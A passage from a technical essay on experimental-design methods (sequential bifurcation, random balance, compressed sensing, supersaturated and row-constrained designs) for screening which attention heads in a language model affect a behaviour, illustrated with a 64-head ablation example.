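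A later version, in *Improving the efficiency and efficacy of controlled sequential bifurcation* (Wan, Ankenman and Nelson, 2010), makes the test fully sequential, so it can stop after any run. *Factor Screening for Simulation with Multiple Responses* (Shi, Kleijnen and Liu, 2012) uses this test, a form of Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each repeat, the experimenter subtracts a fixed reference value from the new estimate of the group's effect and adds the result to a running total. Testing continues while the total stays between two limits, which move closer together as the repeats accumulate. The group counts as important if the total crosses the upper limit and unimportant if it crosses the lower one.

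Borderline cases take up most of the runs. In one of their simulated searches with ten factors, the test of all ten together ended after 39 repeats. The tests of the two smallest single effects, which were at or just above Δ₀, each took more than 3,000 repeats.

Shi and colleagues also extend the method to several scores at once. One model run can produce many scores, such as a logit difference on each of two kinds of question, so measuring a second score takes hardly any extra computation. A group stays in the search if it matters for at least one score. But a factor can raise one score and lower another, so the experimenter can group factors only if their signs agree on every score or are opposite in the same way.

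A simulation of a Chinese logistics company had 26 inputs and two outputs: the time a part spends in the system and the number of parts delivered per month. A joint search covering both outputs took 233 simulation runs, while two separate searches, one for each output, took 355 in total. Both approaches found the same five inputs.

To check the result, Shi and colleagues fitted a second-order polynomial to the five inputs and used it to predict the outputs at ten new settings in which all 26 inputs varied. None of the prediction errors was significant. This check took 630 runs, far more than the search itself. A model with only main effects explained about 70% of the variation in each output, compared with 96% for the polynomial, so additivity would have been a poor assumption for the search.

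However, they doubt that testing one group at a time controls the error rates of the whole search. Shi, Xie and Wan (2023), in *Top-m Factor Screening for Stochastic Simulation*, repeat this criticism and add that users often don't know what thresholds to set. In their version, the user chooses how many factors to find and how many runs to use at each step. The procedure always splits the group with the largest effect. If the effects all have the same sign, no member of a group can have a larger effect than the group, so the first single factor to rank above all other factors and groups must have the largest effect. In the noise-free 64-head example, this finds head 12 after 8 runs.

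When measurements are noisy, the hard part is identifying the group with the largest effect. The researchers use a method called successive rejects, which measures all the groups, discards the one with the smallest estimated effect, and repeats this on the others with the remaining runs until one group is left.

### Ninety-two factors in a supply chain

Kleijnen and colleagues tested sequential bifurcation on a simulated supply chain for an Ericsson factory in Sweden. The largest of their three models had 92 factors, and the response was the average weekly cost. The factors included demand, the share of products that passed each test station, and the speed of transport between operations. A single run took 40 minutes, even after they rewrote the code to make it faster.

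The researchers put the 13 factors outside the company's control at the end of the list, expecting them to matter most, and made the first split there. These 13 factors accounted for 82% of the total effect. Later, a single comparison removed the 30 factors numbered 50 to 79. After 21 combinations of settings, the search ended with a shortlist of 11 factors: the demand for one popular product, the pass rates of six test stations and four kinds of transport. Demand had by far the largest effect, and the search had isolated it after ten steps.

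The researchers simulated each combination five times, which took 105 runs and 70 hours of computing. Testing the factors one at a time with the same number of repeats would have taken 465 runs and 310 hours. Because they expected interactions, the researchers added mirror-image runs, which roughly doubled the work. The shortlist stayed the same but the effect sizes changed, so the factors did interact.

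To check whether they had missed anything, they held the important factors at their usual values and moved all the others from low to high together. The cost did not change significantly (*t* = 1.53). This gives the shortlist some support, but they used a different model of the supply chain, with 78 factors, and moving factors together would again hide effects that cancel.

The ranking also depends on how much each factor changed. Ericsson could not supply realistic ranges, so the researchers changed most factors by 5% and transport speeds by 25%. The wider range may partly explain why four of the eleven shortlisted factors concern transport.

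### The run that ablates everything

A factory is still plausible when all 92 settings change at once, most of them by 5%. Ablating all 64 attention heads is far more drastic. With zero or mean ablation, the heads no longer carry any information from one position in the text to another, so the model predicts the next word almost entirely from the one before it. The search ablates all 64 heads in its second run and most of them in many later runs. Mirror runs have the same problem, since the mirror image of a run with 8 heads ablated has 56 ablated.

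The search can also miss active heads if the network no longer works. Suppose the score in the example cannot fall below 3, because by then the model has lost all information about the right answer. Then *y*(32) and *y*(64) are both 3, so heads 33 to 64 seem to have no effect and the search drops head 50.

Activation patching makes the run less extreme. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ only in the name of a landmark, patching every head puts the network in a normal state, in which it gives its usual answer to the second prompt. Runs that patch only some of the heads still mix information from both prompts.

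The other solution is to ablate each group alone, leaving all other heads intact. Starting with eight groups of eight takes 9 runs, including the baseline, and narrows the search to heads 9 to 16 and 49 to 56. Ablating heads 9 to 16 lowers the score by 7. The experimenter then ablates only heads 9 to 12, which lowers it by 4, and attributes the other 3 to heads 13 to 16. Splitting both groups in this way takes eight more runs, for a total of 17. That is only two more than before, and no run ablates more than eight heads. Kramár and colleagues tried a hierarchical search of this kind on language models.

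Inferring the second half's effect by subtraction assumes that the effects of the two halves add up to the effect of the whole group. Measuring both halves raises the total to 25 runs, but it tests this assumption and so exposes interactions between the halves. With small groups, the search can miss redundant heads that are in different groups. If either head 12 or head 50 is enough to keep the answer right, ablating their groups one at a time changes nothing, and the experimenter finds neither. The original search would find at least head 50, because it keeps the earlier heads ablated.

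### Adaptive search or masks fixed in advance

Sequential bifurcation needs few runs because each result determines which mask to try next, but this means the runs can't all happen at once. In the 64-head example, the 15 runs form six rounds, and each round has to finish before the next can start. If each run requires training a model for a day, the search takes six days. With 65 machines, the experimenter could train all the models for one-at-a-time testing in a single day, but this would use more than four times as much computing.

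Kleijnen and colleagues point out that an agricultural trial may have to fit into one growing season, whereas computers normally ran simulations one after another, so waiting for each result before starting the next run added no time. They described parallel computers as an exception in 2003, but the hardware that runs language models is now normally parallel.

Splitting into quarters instead of halves takes fewer rounds but can take more runs. The first round measures *y*(0), *y*(16), *y*(32), *y*(48) and *y*(64), the second splits the two active quarters, and the third splits the three active groups of four, for a total of 20 runs. Another option is to use a fixed design in each round and drop candidates between rounds.

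Masks fixed in advance can all run at the same time, and an orthogonal set of them makes better use of noisy measurements. Sequential bifurcation estimates the effect of head 12 as the difference between *y*(12) and *y*(11), so without repeats it is no more precise than one-at-a-time testing. Fixed masks are also easier to reuse. To study another behaviour later, an experimenter can score the same ablated models again, whereas an adaptive search has followed the groups that mattered for the first behaviour and may have dropped the heads that matter for the second.

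## Random balance and the dispute over it

An orthogonal set of masks needs more runs than there are candidates. In *Random Balance Experimentation*, Satterthwaite (1959) proposed choosing the masks at random instead, using as many as the experimenter can run. Other statisticians objected at once, and most of their objections apply equally to ablations.

### Shuffling the masks

To draw 32 masks for the 64-head model, the experimenter writes "ablated" on 16 cards and "intact" on another 16, shuffles them and deals one card to each run. These cards determine the runs in which head 1 is ablated. The experimenter then reshuffles and deals again for each of the other 63 heads. Each head is ablated in exactly half the runs, in a pattern independent of the other heads' patterns. Tossing a coin for every head in every run is simpler, but some heads will then be ablated more often than others.

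The estimated effect of a head is the average score of the 16 runs with the head off minus the average of the 16 runs with it on. Anscombe (1959), in *Quick Analysis Methods for Random Balance Screening Experiments*, describes a graphical version that he credits to Satterthwaite. The experimenter makes a scatter plot of the response against each factor and picks the factor with the clearest trend. They subtract its apparent effect from all the responses, plot the remainders against the other factors, and repeat until no plot shows a convincing trend.

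Anscombe tried this on made-up data with eight factors, each at two to five levels. He drew 12 of the 4,320 possible combinations. Only one factor, F, had any effect. The yields averaged 50 at its low level and 90 at its high level, with a standard deviation of 10. The diagram for F stood out clearly, because all six yields at the high level were above all six at the low level. A quick test by John Tukey counts the points outside the overlap of the two levels. The count here is 12, and 9 is enough for significance at the 1% level. After Anscombe subtracted the effect of F, the estimated effect of one inert factor was just over two standard errors from zero, which he did not consider remarkable.

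### Why inert heads look active

Each scatter diagram ignores all the other heads, but their effects are still in the scores. Suppose there are *n* runs, each head is off in half of them, and heads *j* and *k* are off together in *a* runs. The correlation between their patterns is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{4a}{n} - 1,$$

which is zero if they are off together in exactly a quarter of the runs. In an additive model, the estimated effect of head *j* is

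$$\hat\beta_j = \beta_j + \sum_{k \neq j} r_{jk}\,\beta_k + \text{noise}.$$

So the estimated effect of head *j* includes a share of every other head's effect, in proportion to its correlation with that head. If a head is in the same state as head 12 in 24 of the 32 runs, the correlation is 0.5, and the head seems to lower the score by 2 even if it does nothing. There is a slightly better than even chance that at least one of the other 63 heads is in the same state as head 12 in 24 or more runs, or in the opposite state in 24 or more.

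The correlations average zero over all possible shuffles, and Anscombe shows that their squares average 1/(*n* − 1). The noise contributes 4σ²/*n*, as in an orthogonal design. Replacing *n* − 1 by *n*, which makes little difference, gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_j) \approx \frac{4\sigma^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} \beta_k^2}{n}.$$

Mauro and Burns credit this result, in a slightly different form, to Mauro and Smith (1984), in *Factor Screening in Simulation*.

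In the 64-head example, 4σ² is 1 and the squared effects of heads 12, 13 and 50 are 16, 9 and 4. With 32 runs, the estimated effect of an inert head has a variance of 30/32, or a standard deviation of about 0.97. Head 12 is easy to find, and head 13 usually is too. Head 50, whose effect is 2, is only about two standard deviations from zero. On average, two or three of the 61 inert heads will look at least as important.

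Measurement noise accounts for only a thirtieth of this variance. Removing it completely, for example by averaging each run over many more prompts, would reduce the standard deviation from 0.97 to 0.95. Similarly, Mauro found in his calculations for 60 and 240 factors that increasing the effects from two to four times the noise made little difference to how many active factors random balance found.

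Subtracting the large effects helps much more. When the experimenter finds head 12 and subtracts its effect, the sum of squares falls from 29 to 13 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.66. Subtracting head 13 as well reduces the standard deviation to about 0.4, so head 50 is now five standard deviations from zero. In practice the figures are slightly worse, because the subtracted effects are estimates. The first step can also go wrong, because an inert head that resembles both head 12 and head 13 could have the clearest trend.

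Ablating fewer heads per run hardly affects the scatter, at least when the noise is this low. If each head is off in a fraction *q* of the runs, the noise term becomes σ²/(*nq*(1 − *q*)), but the term for the other heads' effects stays the same. With 8 of the 64 heads off in an average run, the standard deviation for an inert head is 0.99 instead of 0.97. An experimenter who is worried about damaging the network can therefore ablate fewer heads and lose little precision. But each average for the ablated state then comes from just four runs, so one odd score affects it more.

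### The arguments of 1959

*Technometrics* published the papers by Satterthwaite and by T. A. Budne, who also promoted the method, along with a discussion by W. J. Youden, Oscar Kempthorne, Tukey, George Box and J. S. Hunter. One disagreement was about how many factors an experiment should include. Hardie (1963), in *A Multivariable Screening Procedure Adaptable to Electronic Computers*, quotes Satterthwaite's complaint that engineers often have compelling reasons to study 10 to 100 variables together, many of them at five to ten levels, and that established statistical principles gave them almost no guidance.

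Budne argued that the usual error rates cover only the variables in the experiment. If the experimenter has left out the one that matters, the real risk of failure is large and nobody can measure it. Youden trusted experimenters more. He thought the strongest weapon of research was the ability of trained investigators to pick out the factors worth studying.

Youden's position is reasonable for a chemist who has run a process for years. It is harder to apply to a language model, where researchers usually have little reason to expect head 12 to matter more than head 31. Leaving heads out to keep the experiment small would be largely guesswork, so Budne has the better case here.

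Box objected that a random balance estimate is unbiased only on average over all the designs the experimenter might have drawn. Within the design actually used, the correlations are fixed, and so is the error they cause. If an inert head happens to share head 12's state in 24 of 32 runs, repeating those runs a thousand times would remove the noise but still give the inert head an estimated effect of about −2, plus any contribution from the other active heads. As Mauro and Burns summarise the argument, averaging over designs moves the bias from the formula for the mean into the variance, which then contains a term for every other factor.

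Anscombe made a similar point. Random designs may work well on average, he wrote, "but should I trust to one now on this occasion?" He added that the same objection applies to Monte Carlo methods, which use random numbers in computations, and to randomising the layout of a conventional experiment. Randomising the layout seemed to him a less drastic use of chance, however.

In the worst case, two heads are always in the same state or always in opposite states, and no analysis can separate their effects. With 64 heads and 32 runs, this happens in about one design in 150,000. Partial confounding is common, though, and a typical design of this size has about two pairs of heads with a correlation of at least 0.625, positive or negative.

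Anscombe also qualified the claim that random balance can handle factors with any number of levels. Factors with many levels are more confounded with each other by chance, so he recommended at least eight runs for each level of the factor with the most levels. An experiment with the ten-level factors Satterthwaite had in mind would need at least 80 runs. One with heads that are either intact or ablated would need at least 16, but this rule only limits the confounding between any two given heads and does not adjust for the number of heads.

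The critics also considered random balance inefficient. In the 64-head example, the orthogonal design estimated each effect with a standard deviation of 0.12 in 68 runs. Random balance with separate averages would need 2,040 runs to match that, and 60 runs just to match the precision of one-at-a-time testing, which needs 65. Random balance does much better against one-at-a-time testing when measurements are noisier. If the standard deviation of the noise were 2 instead of 0.5, one-at-a-time testing would estimate each effect with a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 0.84 for 64 random masks.

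Anscombe thought it might well be possible to find a more efficient systematic design in every case. But he credited random balance with being simple enough for experimenters with little statistical training to use, whose practical alternatives were to study a few factors or change factors one at a time. He also credited it with prompting the statisticians who favoured systematic designs to work on screening many factors with few observations.

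### Random balance against group screening

Later simulations by Mauro and Burns support using random balance when very few runs are available. With 20 runs for 100 factors, group screening usually missed the largest effect. Random balance found it about 95% of the time, and found an effect about two thirds as large 50% of the time, using a significance test with a 5% false alarm rate for each factor. With 42 runs the two methods were roughly equal, and with 62 or 84 runs group screening was clearly better.

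The number of runs at which group screening starts to outperform random balance depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. For active effects that all had the same size and sign, Mauro put the crossover at about 45% of the runs of a full orthogonal design if 10% of the inert factors may pass the screen, and at about 60% if 20% may pass. He cautions that the crossover varies widely with the number of factors and how many are active.

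When half the effects were negative, the crossover rose by about 15 percentage points, because cancellation hurts group screening but does not affect random balance. Random masks put the opposed heads 50 and 51 in different states in about half the runs. Adding head 51 increases the standard deviation for an inert head only from 0.97 to 1.03.

Unlike group screening, random balance doesn't require the experimenter to guess how many factors are active, and the number of runs is known in advance. But its performance falls more steeply as the share of active factors rises, and it finds far fewer of them when the false-alarm rate must be very low.

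### What compressed sensing changed

All these comparisons test each factor separately, and much of the case against random balance depends on that. If the experimenter knew that only heads 12, 13 and 50 were active and fitted all three effects together by least squares, head 12's effect would no longer distort the other estimates. Each estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 with 32 runs. Correlation between the masks would then only reduce precision somewhat. For two factors, Anscombe shows that a correlation of *r* multiplies the efficiency by 1 − *r*², so even a correlation of 0.5 raises the standard deviation by only 15%.

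The experimenter doesn't know which three heads to fit, and there are 41,664 ways to choose three from 64. Without noise, however, two different sets can explain the same scores only if the patterns of the heads involved, at most six, are linearly dependent, possibly together with the intercept. This almost never happens with 32 random masks, so the experimenter can nearly always identify the right set from the scores, even though there are twice as many heads as runs.

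As early as 1959, Anscombe mentioned work by Beale and Mallows, who estimated all the effects together by assuming that most of them were small. They found that a little prior information of this kind made good estimates possible. They did not have a proof that random masks would suffice, or a fast way to find the right set among a huge number of possibilities.

In the mid-2000s, compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, provided a bound on how many random measurements are enough and a method for estimating the effects, mainly through work by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho. Suppose *s* of *p* candidates are active and the effects are additive. If the number of random masks is at least a constant times *s* log(*p*/*s*), then with high probability the experimenter can recover the effects by choosing, among all the coefficients that fit the scores, those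 with the smallest sum of absolute values. The recovery is exact if there is no noise, and otherwise the error is at most proportional to the noise. The lasso penalizes the same sum.

The Gauss–Dantzig selector, which Draguljić and colleagues used in their most sensitive screen, begins with a method that Candès and Tao developed. The method chooses the coefficients with the smallest total absolute value that keep every candidate's correlation with the residuals within a chosen limit. This resembles Satterthwaite's rule of continuing until no scatter diagram shows a trend, but the method chooses all the coefficients together, so it does not depend on picking the right candidate first.

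The theory also makes chance confounding easier to control. For coin-toss masks and *n* runs, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of two given candidates having a correlation greater than *t* in either direction is at most 2exp(−*nt*²/2). For 1,000 candidates, 148 runs are therefore enough for a 99% chance that all the correlations are at most 0.5, and for a million candidates, 258 runs are enough. The experimenter can also calculate the correlations before running anything, and draw new masks if some are too high.

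Anscombe's question about whether to trust a single design now has a better answer too. One successful draw works for every possible set of *s* active candidates, so the result is more than an average over designs. But success depends on how larger sets of columns behave, not only pairs. No practical method can check this for a large design, so the experimenter still has to rely on the probability that the draw succeeded.

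The theory helps less when many candidates have small effects. If each of the 61 inert heads changed the score by 0.5, no fit with only three heads could account for them. Their effects would act as extra noise, raising the standard deviation of an estimated effect from 0.18 to about 0.71. Random balance relied on effect sparsity, which Budne called "mal-distribution", as much as compressed sensing does, so the claim that the method assumes little was only partly right.

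Interactions also add scatter to the estimates. For the two redundant heads from earlier, random masks correctly give each a main effect of about −2.5. But their redundancy adds as much scatter to the other estimates as a third head with an effect of that size would, and an additive fit cannot remove that scatter.

The charge of inefficiency also partly holds. Kramár and colleagues later applied the comparison of averages under random masks to language models, in a method called Subsampling, which has the same scatter. Fitting the effects together removes most of that scatter when few candidates are active, but random masks still have larger correlations than necessary. According to Mauro and Burns, Booth and Cox showed in 1962 that systematic designs with fewer runs than factors are generally more efficient than random ones. Mauro and Burns left such designs out of their own comparison because,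 in 1984, the published tables still stopped at 36 factors and there was no efficient general method for constructing larger designs.

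## Building designs with fewer runs than candidates

Random masks leave some pairs of candidates badly confounded by chance. In 1962, Booth and Cox proposed choosing the masks to minimize the unavoidable confounding. They worked with supersaturated designs, in which the number of runs, *n*, is smaller than *m* + 1 for *m* candidates.

### How close to orthogonal a small design can get

Each candidate has a column of *n* signs, one for each run, with +1 where the candidate is ablated and −1 where it is intact. The inner product of two columns, $s_{ij}$, is the number of runs in which candidates *i* and *j* are in the same state minus the number in which they differ. If every candidate is ablated in half the runs, $s_{ij}/n$ is the correlation between the two columns.

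An orthogonal design makes every $s_{ij}$ zero, which is impossible with so few runs. Each column is a vector in *n* dimensions, and two columns are perpendicular when their inner product is zero. Balanced columns are also perpendicular to the intercept's column of +1s. That leaves *n* − 1 dimensions, so at most *n* − 1 candidates can be mutually perpendicular.

A non-zero $s_{ij}$ distorts both estimates. Suppose two heads have $s_{ij} = 8$ in 32 runs, a correlation of 0.25. If ablating the first lowers the score by 4 and ablating the second lowers it by 2, comparing average scores with and without each ablation gives −4.5 for the first head and −3 for the second.

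Booth and Cox judged a design by the average of $s_{ij}^2$ over all pairs of candidates, known as E(s²). Bulutoglu and Cheng (2004), in *Construction of E(s^2)-optimal supersaturated designs*, credit Nguyen and, independently, Tang and Wu with a lower bound for balanced designs:

$$E(s^2) \ge \frac{n^2(m-n+1)}{(n-1)(m-1)}.$$

One way to derive the bound is from the *m* × *m* matrix of all the inner products. Each diagonal entry is *n*, so the eigenvalues add up to *mn*. At most *n* − 1 of them are non-zero, because the columns span at most *n* − 1 dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at $m^2n^2/(n-1)$, when the *n* − 1 eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the diagonal entries' contribution, $mn^2$, and dividing by the number of other entries, *m*(*m* − 1), gives the bound.

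### Ten candidates in six runs

Designs of this kind attracted little research for thirty years, until Lin and Wu each published a simple construction in 1993. Lin's starts from an orthogonal design and discards half of it. Woods and Lewis demonstrate this with the 12-run Plackett–Burman design, which has 11 columns. They keep the six runs in which the eleventh column is plus, then delete that column. The other ten columns form a design for ten candidates:

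| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | + | 10 |
| 2 | − | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | + | 6 |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | − | 6 |
| 4 | + | − | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | 6 |
| 5 | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | − | 6 |
| 6 | + | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | − | + | 2 |

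Each column has three pluses, and no two columns are identical or opposite, so any two share a plus in either one or two runs. Columns 1 and 4 are both plus only in run 6 and both minus only in run 1, so they agree in two runs and differ in four, which gives $s_{14} = 2 - 4 = -2$. Columns 1 and 2 are both plus in runs 5 and 6 and both minus in runs 1 and 2, so $s_{12} = 4 - 2 = 2$. Every other pair follows one of these two patterns, so every $s_{ij}^2$ is 4. The bound is 36 × 5 / (5 × 9) = 4, and the design meets it. No other column with three pluses can be added without repeating or reversing an existing one, because there are only 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, and they form ten pairs of opposites.

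The table shows scores for a model that scores 10 when intact. Only candidates 1 and 4 are active, and ablating each one lowers the score by 4. The comparison of averages gives −2.67 for both, but it also gives −2.67 for candidate 2 and +2.67 for candidates 7, 8 and 9, which have no effect.

Fitting the candidates jointly does not single out one explanation here. The same six scores would result if the intact model scored 6, ablating candidate 2 lowered the score by 4, and ablating candidate 8 raised it by 4. They would also result if the intact model scored 2 and ablating candidates 7 and 9 each raised the score by 4. A seventh run with nothing ablated would distinguish the three explanations, as would knowing in advance that ablation can only lower the score. If the true effects were −4 and −3 instead, no other pair would fit the six scores exactly. The design can therefore find two active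 candidates, but only in favourable cases.

### Larger designs

Wu's construction keeps all the runs of an orthogonal design and adds columns for new candidates, each the product of two existing columns. Woods and Lewis use it to extend the 12-run design to 21 candidates. Of the 210 pairs of columns, 120 are orthogonal and the other 90 have a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3. Wu did not prove that such designs minimise E(s²). *On the E(s^2)-optimality of two-level supersaturated designs constructed using Wu's method* (2025) uses the method to construct optimal designs from a wider range of starting arrays.

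A design can meet the simple bound only if *m* is a multiple of *n* − 1, and an even multiple if *n* is not divisible by 4. For ten candidates in ten runs the bound is 1.23, but balanced columns of length 10 cannot have an $s_{ij}^2$ below 4. Bulutoglu and Cheng derive sharper bounds for values of *m* between these multiples. They also construct 20-run designs that meet the simple bound when the number of candidates is any multiple of 19 up to 380.

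For most other sizes, experimenters use a computer search. The most common method, coordinate exchange, starts from random masks. It goes through the entries one at a time, reversing an entry whenever that improves the criterion, and stops when no reversal helps. Because the search can get stuck at a mediocre design, experimenters repeat it from many random starts and keep the best result. A related method swaps a plus and a minus within the same column, which preserves the column's balance.

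None of this requires running the model under study, so it usually takes little compute compared with the ablations. Han and colleagues needed about four minutes on one processor core to construct a design for 200 candidates in about 106 runs and fit a regression to the results. Searching for a design with thousands of runs and thousands of candidates can take days.

A design with a good average can still contain a few badly confounded pairs. *A bit-parallel tabu search algorithm for finding E(s^2)-optimal and minimax-optimal supersaturated designs* (2023) therefore looks for designs that reach the sharper bound on the average and also keep every $s_{ij}$ between −6 and 6.

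### Criteria for other purposes

The original E(s²) requires balance, meaning that each candidate is ablated in exactly half the runs. This rules out an odd number of runs and any design that ablates only a few candidates at a time. Statisticians later added the inner products between each candidate's column and the intercept's column to the average. This version, UE(s²), allows imbalance but penalizes it as another kind of confounding.

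Bayesian D-optimality also works without balance. It uses a prior that each effect is probably close to zero, which acts mathematically like extra runs. The chosen design is the one that leaves the least joint uncertainty about the coefficients, which can include those for interactions. Woods and Lewis report that the choice of design depends little on the strength of the prior. They also cite simulations in which Bayesian D-optimal designs found active factors about as well as E(s²)-optimal ones.

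Both criteria treat positive and negative correlations alike. In 2017, Weese, Smucker and Edwards proposed a criterion that favours small positive correlations, for experiments in which the direction of every effect is known. It makes the $s_{ij}$ as equal as possible while keeping their average positive and UE(s²) close to its minimum. In simulations with known directions, designs built this way found more of the active factors than nearly orthogonal designs did.

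Stallrich, Young and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Design Framework for Lasso Sign Recovery*, explain why. They calculate the probability that the lasso selects exactly the active factors and gives each the right sign. The lasso's penalty, λ, pulls each estimate towards zero, and in an orthogonal design it takes λ off the estimate of every active factor. If all pairs of columns have the same correlation *c*, and the *k* active effects have equal size and the same sign, the loss is only

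$$\frac{\lambda}{1 + c(k-1)}.$$

In one example from Stallrich and colleagues, with ten candidates, ten runs and four active factors, the best value of *c* is 0.14. The loss is then 0.70λ, so active factors are less likely to drop out. But the penalised fit leaves some of the active effects unexplained, and inert candidates now correlate with the unexplained part. On average, this takes an inert candidate 39% of the way to the threshold for entering the model. Stallrich and colleagues prove that, for nearly any penalty, some positive *c* is better than zero when the signs are known. When the signs are unknown, zero is the best value in the example, and at least locally the best over a range of penalties.

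These proofs cover only designs in which all the correlations are equal, and no supersaturated design has that property. Han and colleagues point out that *m* columns with one common positive correlation would be linearly independent, which is impossible with fewer than *m* runs. A search can therefore only approximate such a design. For 20 candidates in 14 runs, with five active effects of known sign, three designs that used the signs performed about equally well and clearly better than a UE(s²)-optimal design.

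The active effects can have different signs, as long as the experimenter knows each sign in advance. If ablating a head should raise the score, the experimenter swaps "ablated" and "intact" in that head's column. But language models contain heads with opposite effects whose signs are rarely known in advance, and a wrong guess turns a helpful positive correlation into a negative one.

Results from Han and colleagues also suggest caution. They propose a variant criterion that scales the positive correlations to the smallest size that the numbers of runs and candidates allow. It gave the best results in their sequential method on two simulated problems. But it did worse than two other criteria in single-batch lasso screens of a standard groundwater model, where they hid the eight real inputs among 80 candidates. Those screens trailed the sequential method by 5.1 units of flow with the new criterion,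 2.6 with the criterion of Weese and her co-authors, and 2.8 with E(s²). Part of the reason may be that the model's inputs have effects in both directions.

### Limiting the ablations in each run

Nearly all these designs ablate about half the candidates in a typical run, which can be too many. Drug researchers face a similar problem when they mix compounds in one well of a laboratory plate, because a well holds only so much liquid and the compounds may precipitate if there are too many. *Large Row-Constrained Supersaturated Designs for High-throughput Screening* (Smucker, Wright and colleagues, 2024) presents designs for this situation, called CRowS. The experimenter sets a limit *c* on the number of compounds per well, and the computer minimises UE(s²) without exceeding it. The search reverses single entries where the limit allows. It also swaps a plus and a minus within a run, which changes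 which compounds are mixed but not how many.

With 144 compounds in 96 wells, raising the limit on compounds per well above 60 to 70, slightly less than half of the compounds, made no measurable difference. Lower limits made the designs worse, but even with 5 or 10 compounds per well, simulated screens reliably found an active compound if its effect was large enough. In further simulations, CRowS detected active compounds more often than testing one compound per well, because each compound appears in several wells. It also outperformed an existing pooling method that reduces each well's result to a yes or no.

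They then ran four real screens, each with 30 inert compounds and one known inhibitor of an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The screen with no limit on compounds per well found the inhibitor, as did one with fewer wells and one with at most ten compounds per well. The screen with at most five missed it. Two of the successful screens also flagged the same inert compound. The results show that the method can work in a laboratory, but one inhibitor and one screen per condition are too few to show how strict the limit can be before the method fails.

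The same kind of limit suits neural networks, which may stop producing the behaviour when half their heads are off. If most of the masks reduce the score to its floor, the runs have similar scores and provide almost no information, even if the columns are orthogonal. If each run switches off at most eight heads, most of the network still works and each head can still affect the score.

One such design for 64 heads needs no computer search. The heads fill a grid of eight rows and eight columns. Eight runs each ablate one row, and eight more each ablate one column. The next eight runs use a Latin square, which assigns one of eight letters to each cell so that every letter occurs once in each row and column. Each of these runs ablates the heads that share one letter. The last eight runs do the same with a second Latin square, chosen so that each of its letters shares exactly one cell with each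 letter of the first.

In these 32 runs, each head is off four times and no two heads are off together more than once. The correlation between two heads is +1/7 if they are ever off together and −1/7 otherwise. Apart from noise, heads 12, 13 and 50, whose effects add up to a drop of 9, can therefore give an inert head an apparent effect of at most 9/7, or about 1.3. The standard deviation of an inert head's apparent effect is about 0.81, compared with 0.99 for random masks that ablate eight heads on average.

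Reversing columns to exploit known signs fits poorly with such a limit, because a head that was intact in most runs would then be ablated in most runs. Interactions can also interfere. CRowS found fewer of the hits when Smucker and colleagues added an interaction that strengthened the joint effect of two active compounds, and more when the interaction weakened it.

### Optimised masks against random ones

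According to Stallrich and colleagues, random designs generally perform poorly when there are few runs. The bound on E(s²) shows how much an optimised design can gain. The squared correlations in random balance average 1/(*n* − 1), so the average of $s_{ij}^2$ is $n^2/(n-1)$. Dividing the bound by this gives

$$\frac{m-n+1}{m-1},$$

which is the smallest fraction of the random confounding that any balanced design can achieve. The table gives the typical correlation (the square root of the average squared correlation) for designs of various sizes:

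| Candidates | Runs | Random masks | Lowest the bound allows | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 64 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 28% |
| 64 | 16 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.101 | 0.095 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.180 | 0.177 | 2% |

The gain from optimising depends on the ratio of runs to candidates. Optimising removes about half of the average squared correlation when there are half as many runs as candidates, and about a tenth when there are a tenth as many. In the 64-head example with 32 balanced masks, it can reduce the standard deviation for an inert head from 0.97 to 0.72 at best. This helps with head 50, but subtracting the effect of head 12 helps slightly more and needs no extra runs.

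Optimising the design helps the most correlated pairs of heads more than the others. With 32 random masks of 64 heads, about two pairs have correlations of at least 0.625 in absolute value. Columns taken from certain error-correcting codes keep every correlation at or below 0.25, and no balanced design of this size can keep them all below 0.25. Reducing the largest correlations matters most when one of the heads involved is important.

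With many more candidates than runs, nearly all confounding is unavoidable, so random masks are almost as good on average as optimised ones. Optimising also matters less when there are plenty of runs for the number of active candidates, because a joint fit can find those candidates with either kind of mask. The choice among optimised designs seems to matter even less if the signs are unknown. Stallrich and colleagues cite three simulation studies that found little difference between the optimisation criteria in how often they led to the right factors.

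A design can also be optimal but useless, as Stallrich and colleagues show by noting that a UE(s²)-optimal design exists for 100 factors in two runs. They recommend calculating the probability of selecting the correct factors before the experiment, using the smallest effect that matters and a guess at how many factors are active. If that probability is close to zero, the experimenter needs more runs, fewer active candidates or larger effects, and rearranging the masks will not help.

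## Finding the active candidates from too few runs

Once the runs are finished, the experimenter must turn the scores into a shortlist. With 64 heads and 32 random masks, the additive model has 65 coefficients to fit to 32 scores. Ordinary least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors, but here infinitely many sets of coefficients make that sum zero.

One way to choose among the exact fits is to take the one whose effects have the smallest sum of squares. For balanced random masks, this fit keeps on average 31/64 of each true effect and spreads the rest over the other heads. The estimate is about −1.9 for head 12, −1.5 for head 13 and −1 for head 50, while for a typical inert head it is about 0.35 in either direction. None of the 64 estimates is zero, so there is still no shortlist.

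Extra runs can make least squares worse. Han and colleagues ranked 80 candidates, five of them active, by their least-squares estimates and kept the top 15. This missed 20% of the active candidates with 70 runs, 60% with 80 runs and 13% with 90. At around 80 runs, there is little freedom in choosing an exact fit, and that fit must also reproduce the noise, often with large coefficients that nearly cancel.

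Effect sparsity reduces the number of sets to consider. If exactly three heads are active, there are only 41,664 possible sets, and a computer can fit each of them by least squares. The right set leaves a sum of squared errors of about 7, all of it from noise. Replacing head 50 with the best-fitting inert head raises the sum to about 29. But longer lists of candidates have far too many sets to try, and the experimenter rarely knows how many candidates are active, so most methods avoid the full search.

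### Adding one candidate at a time

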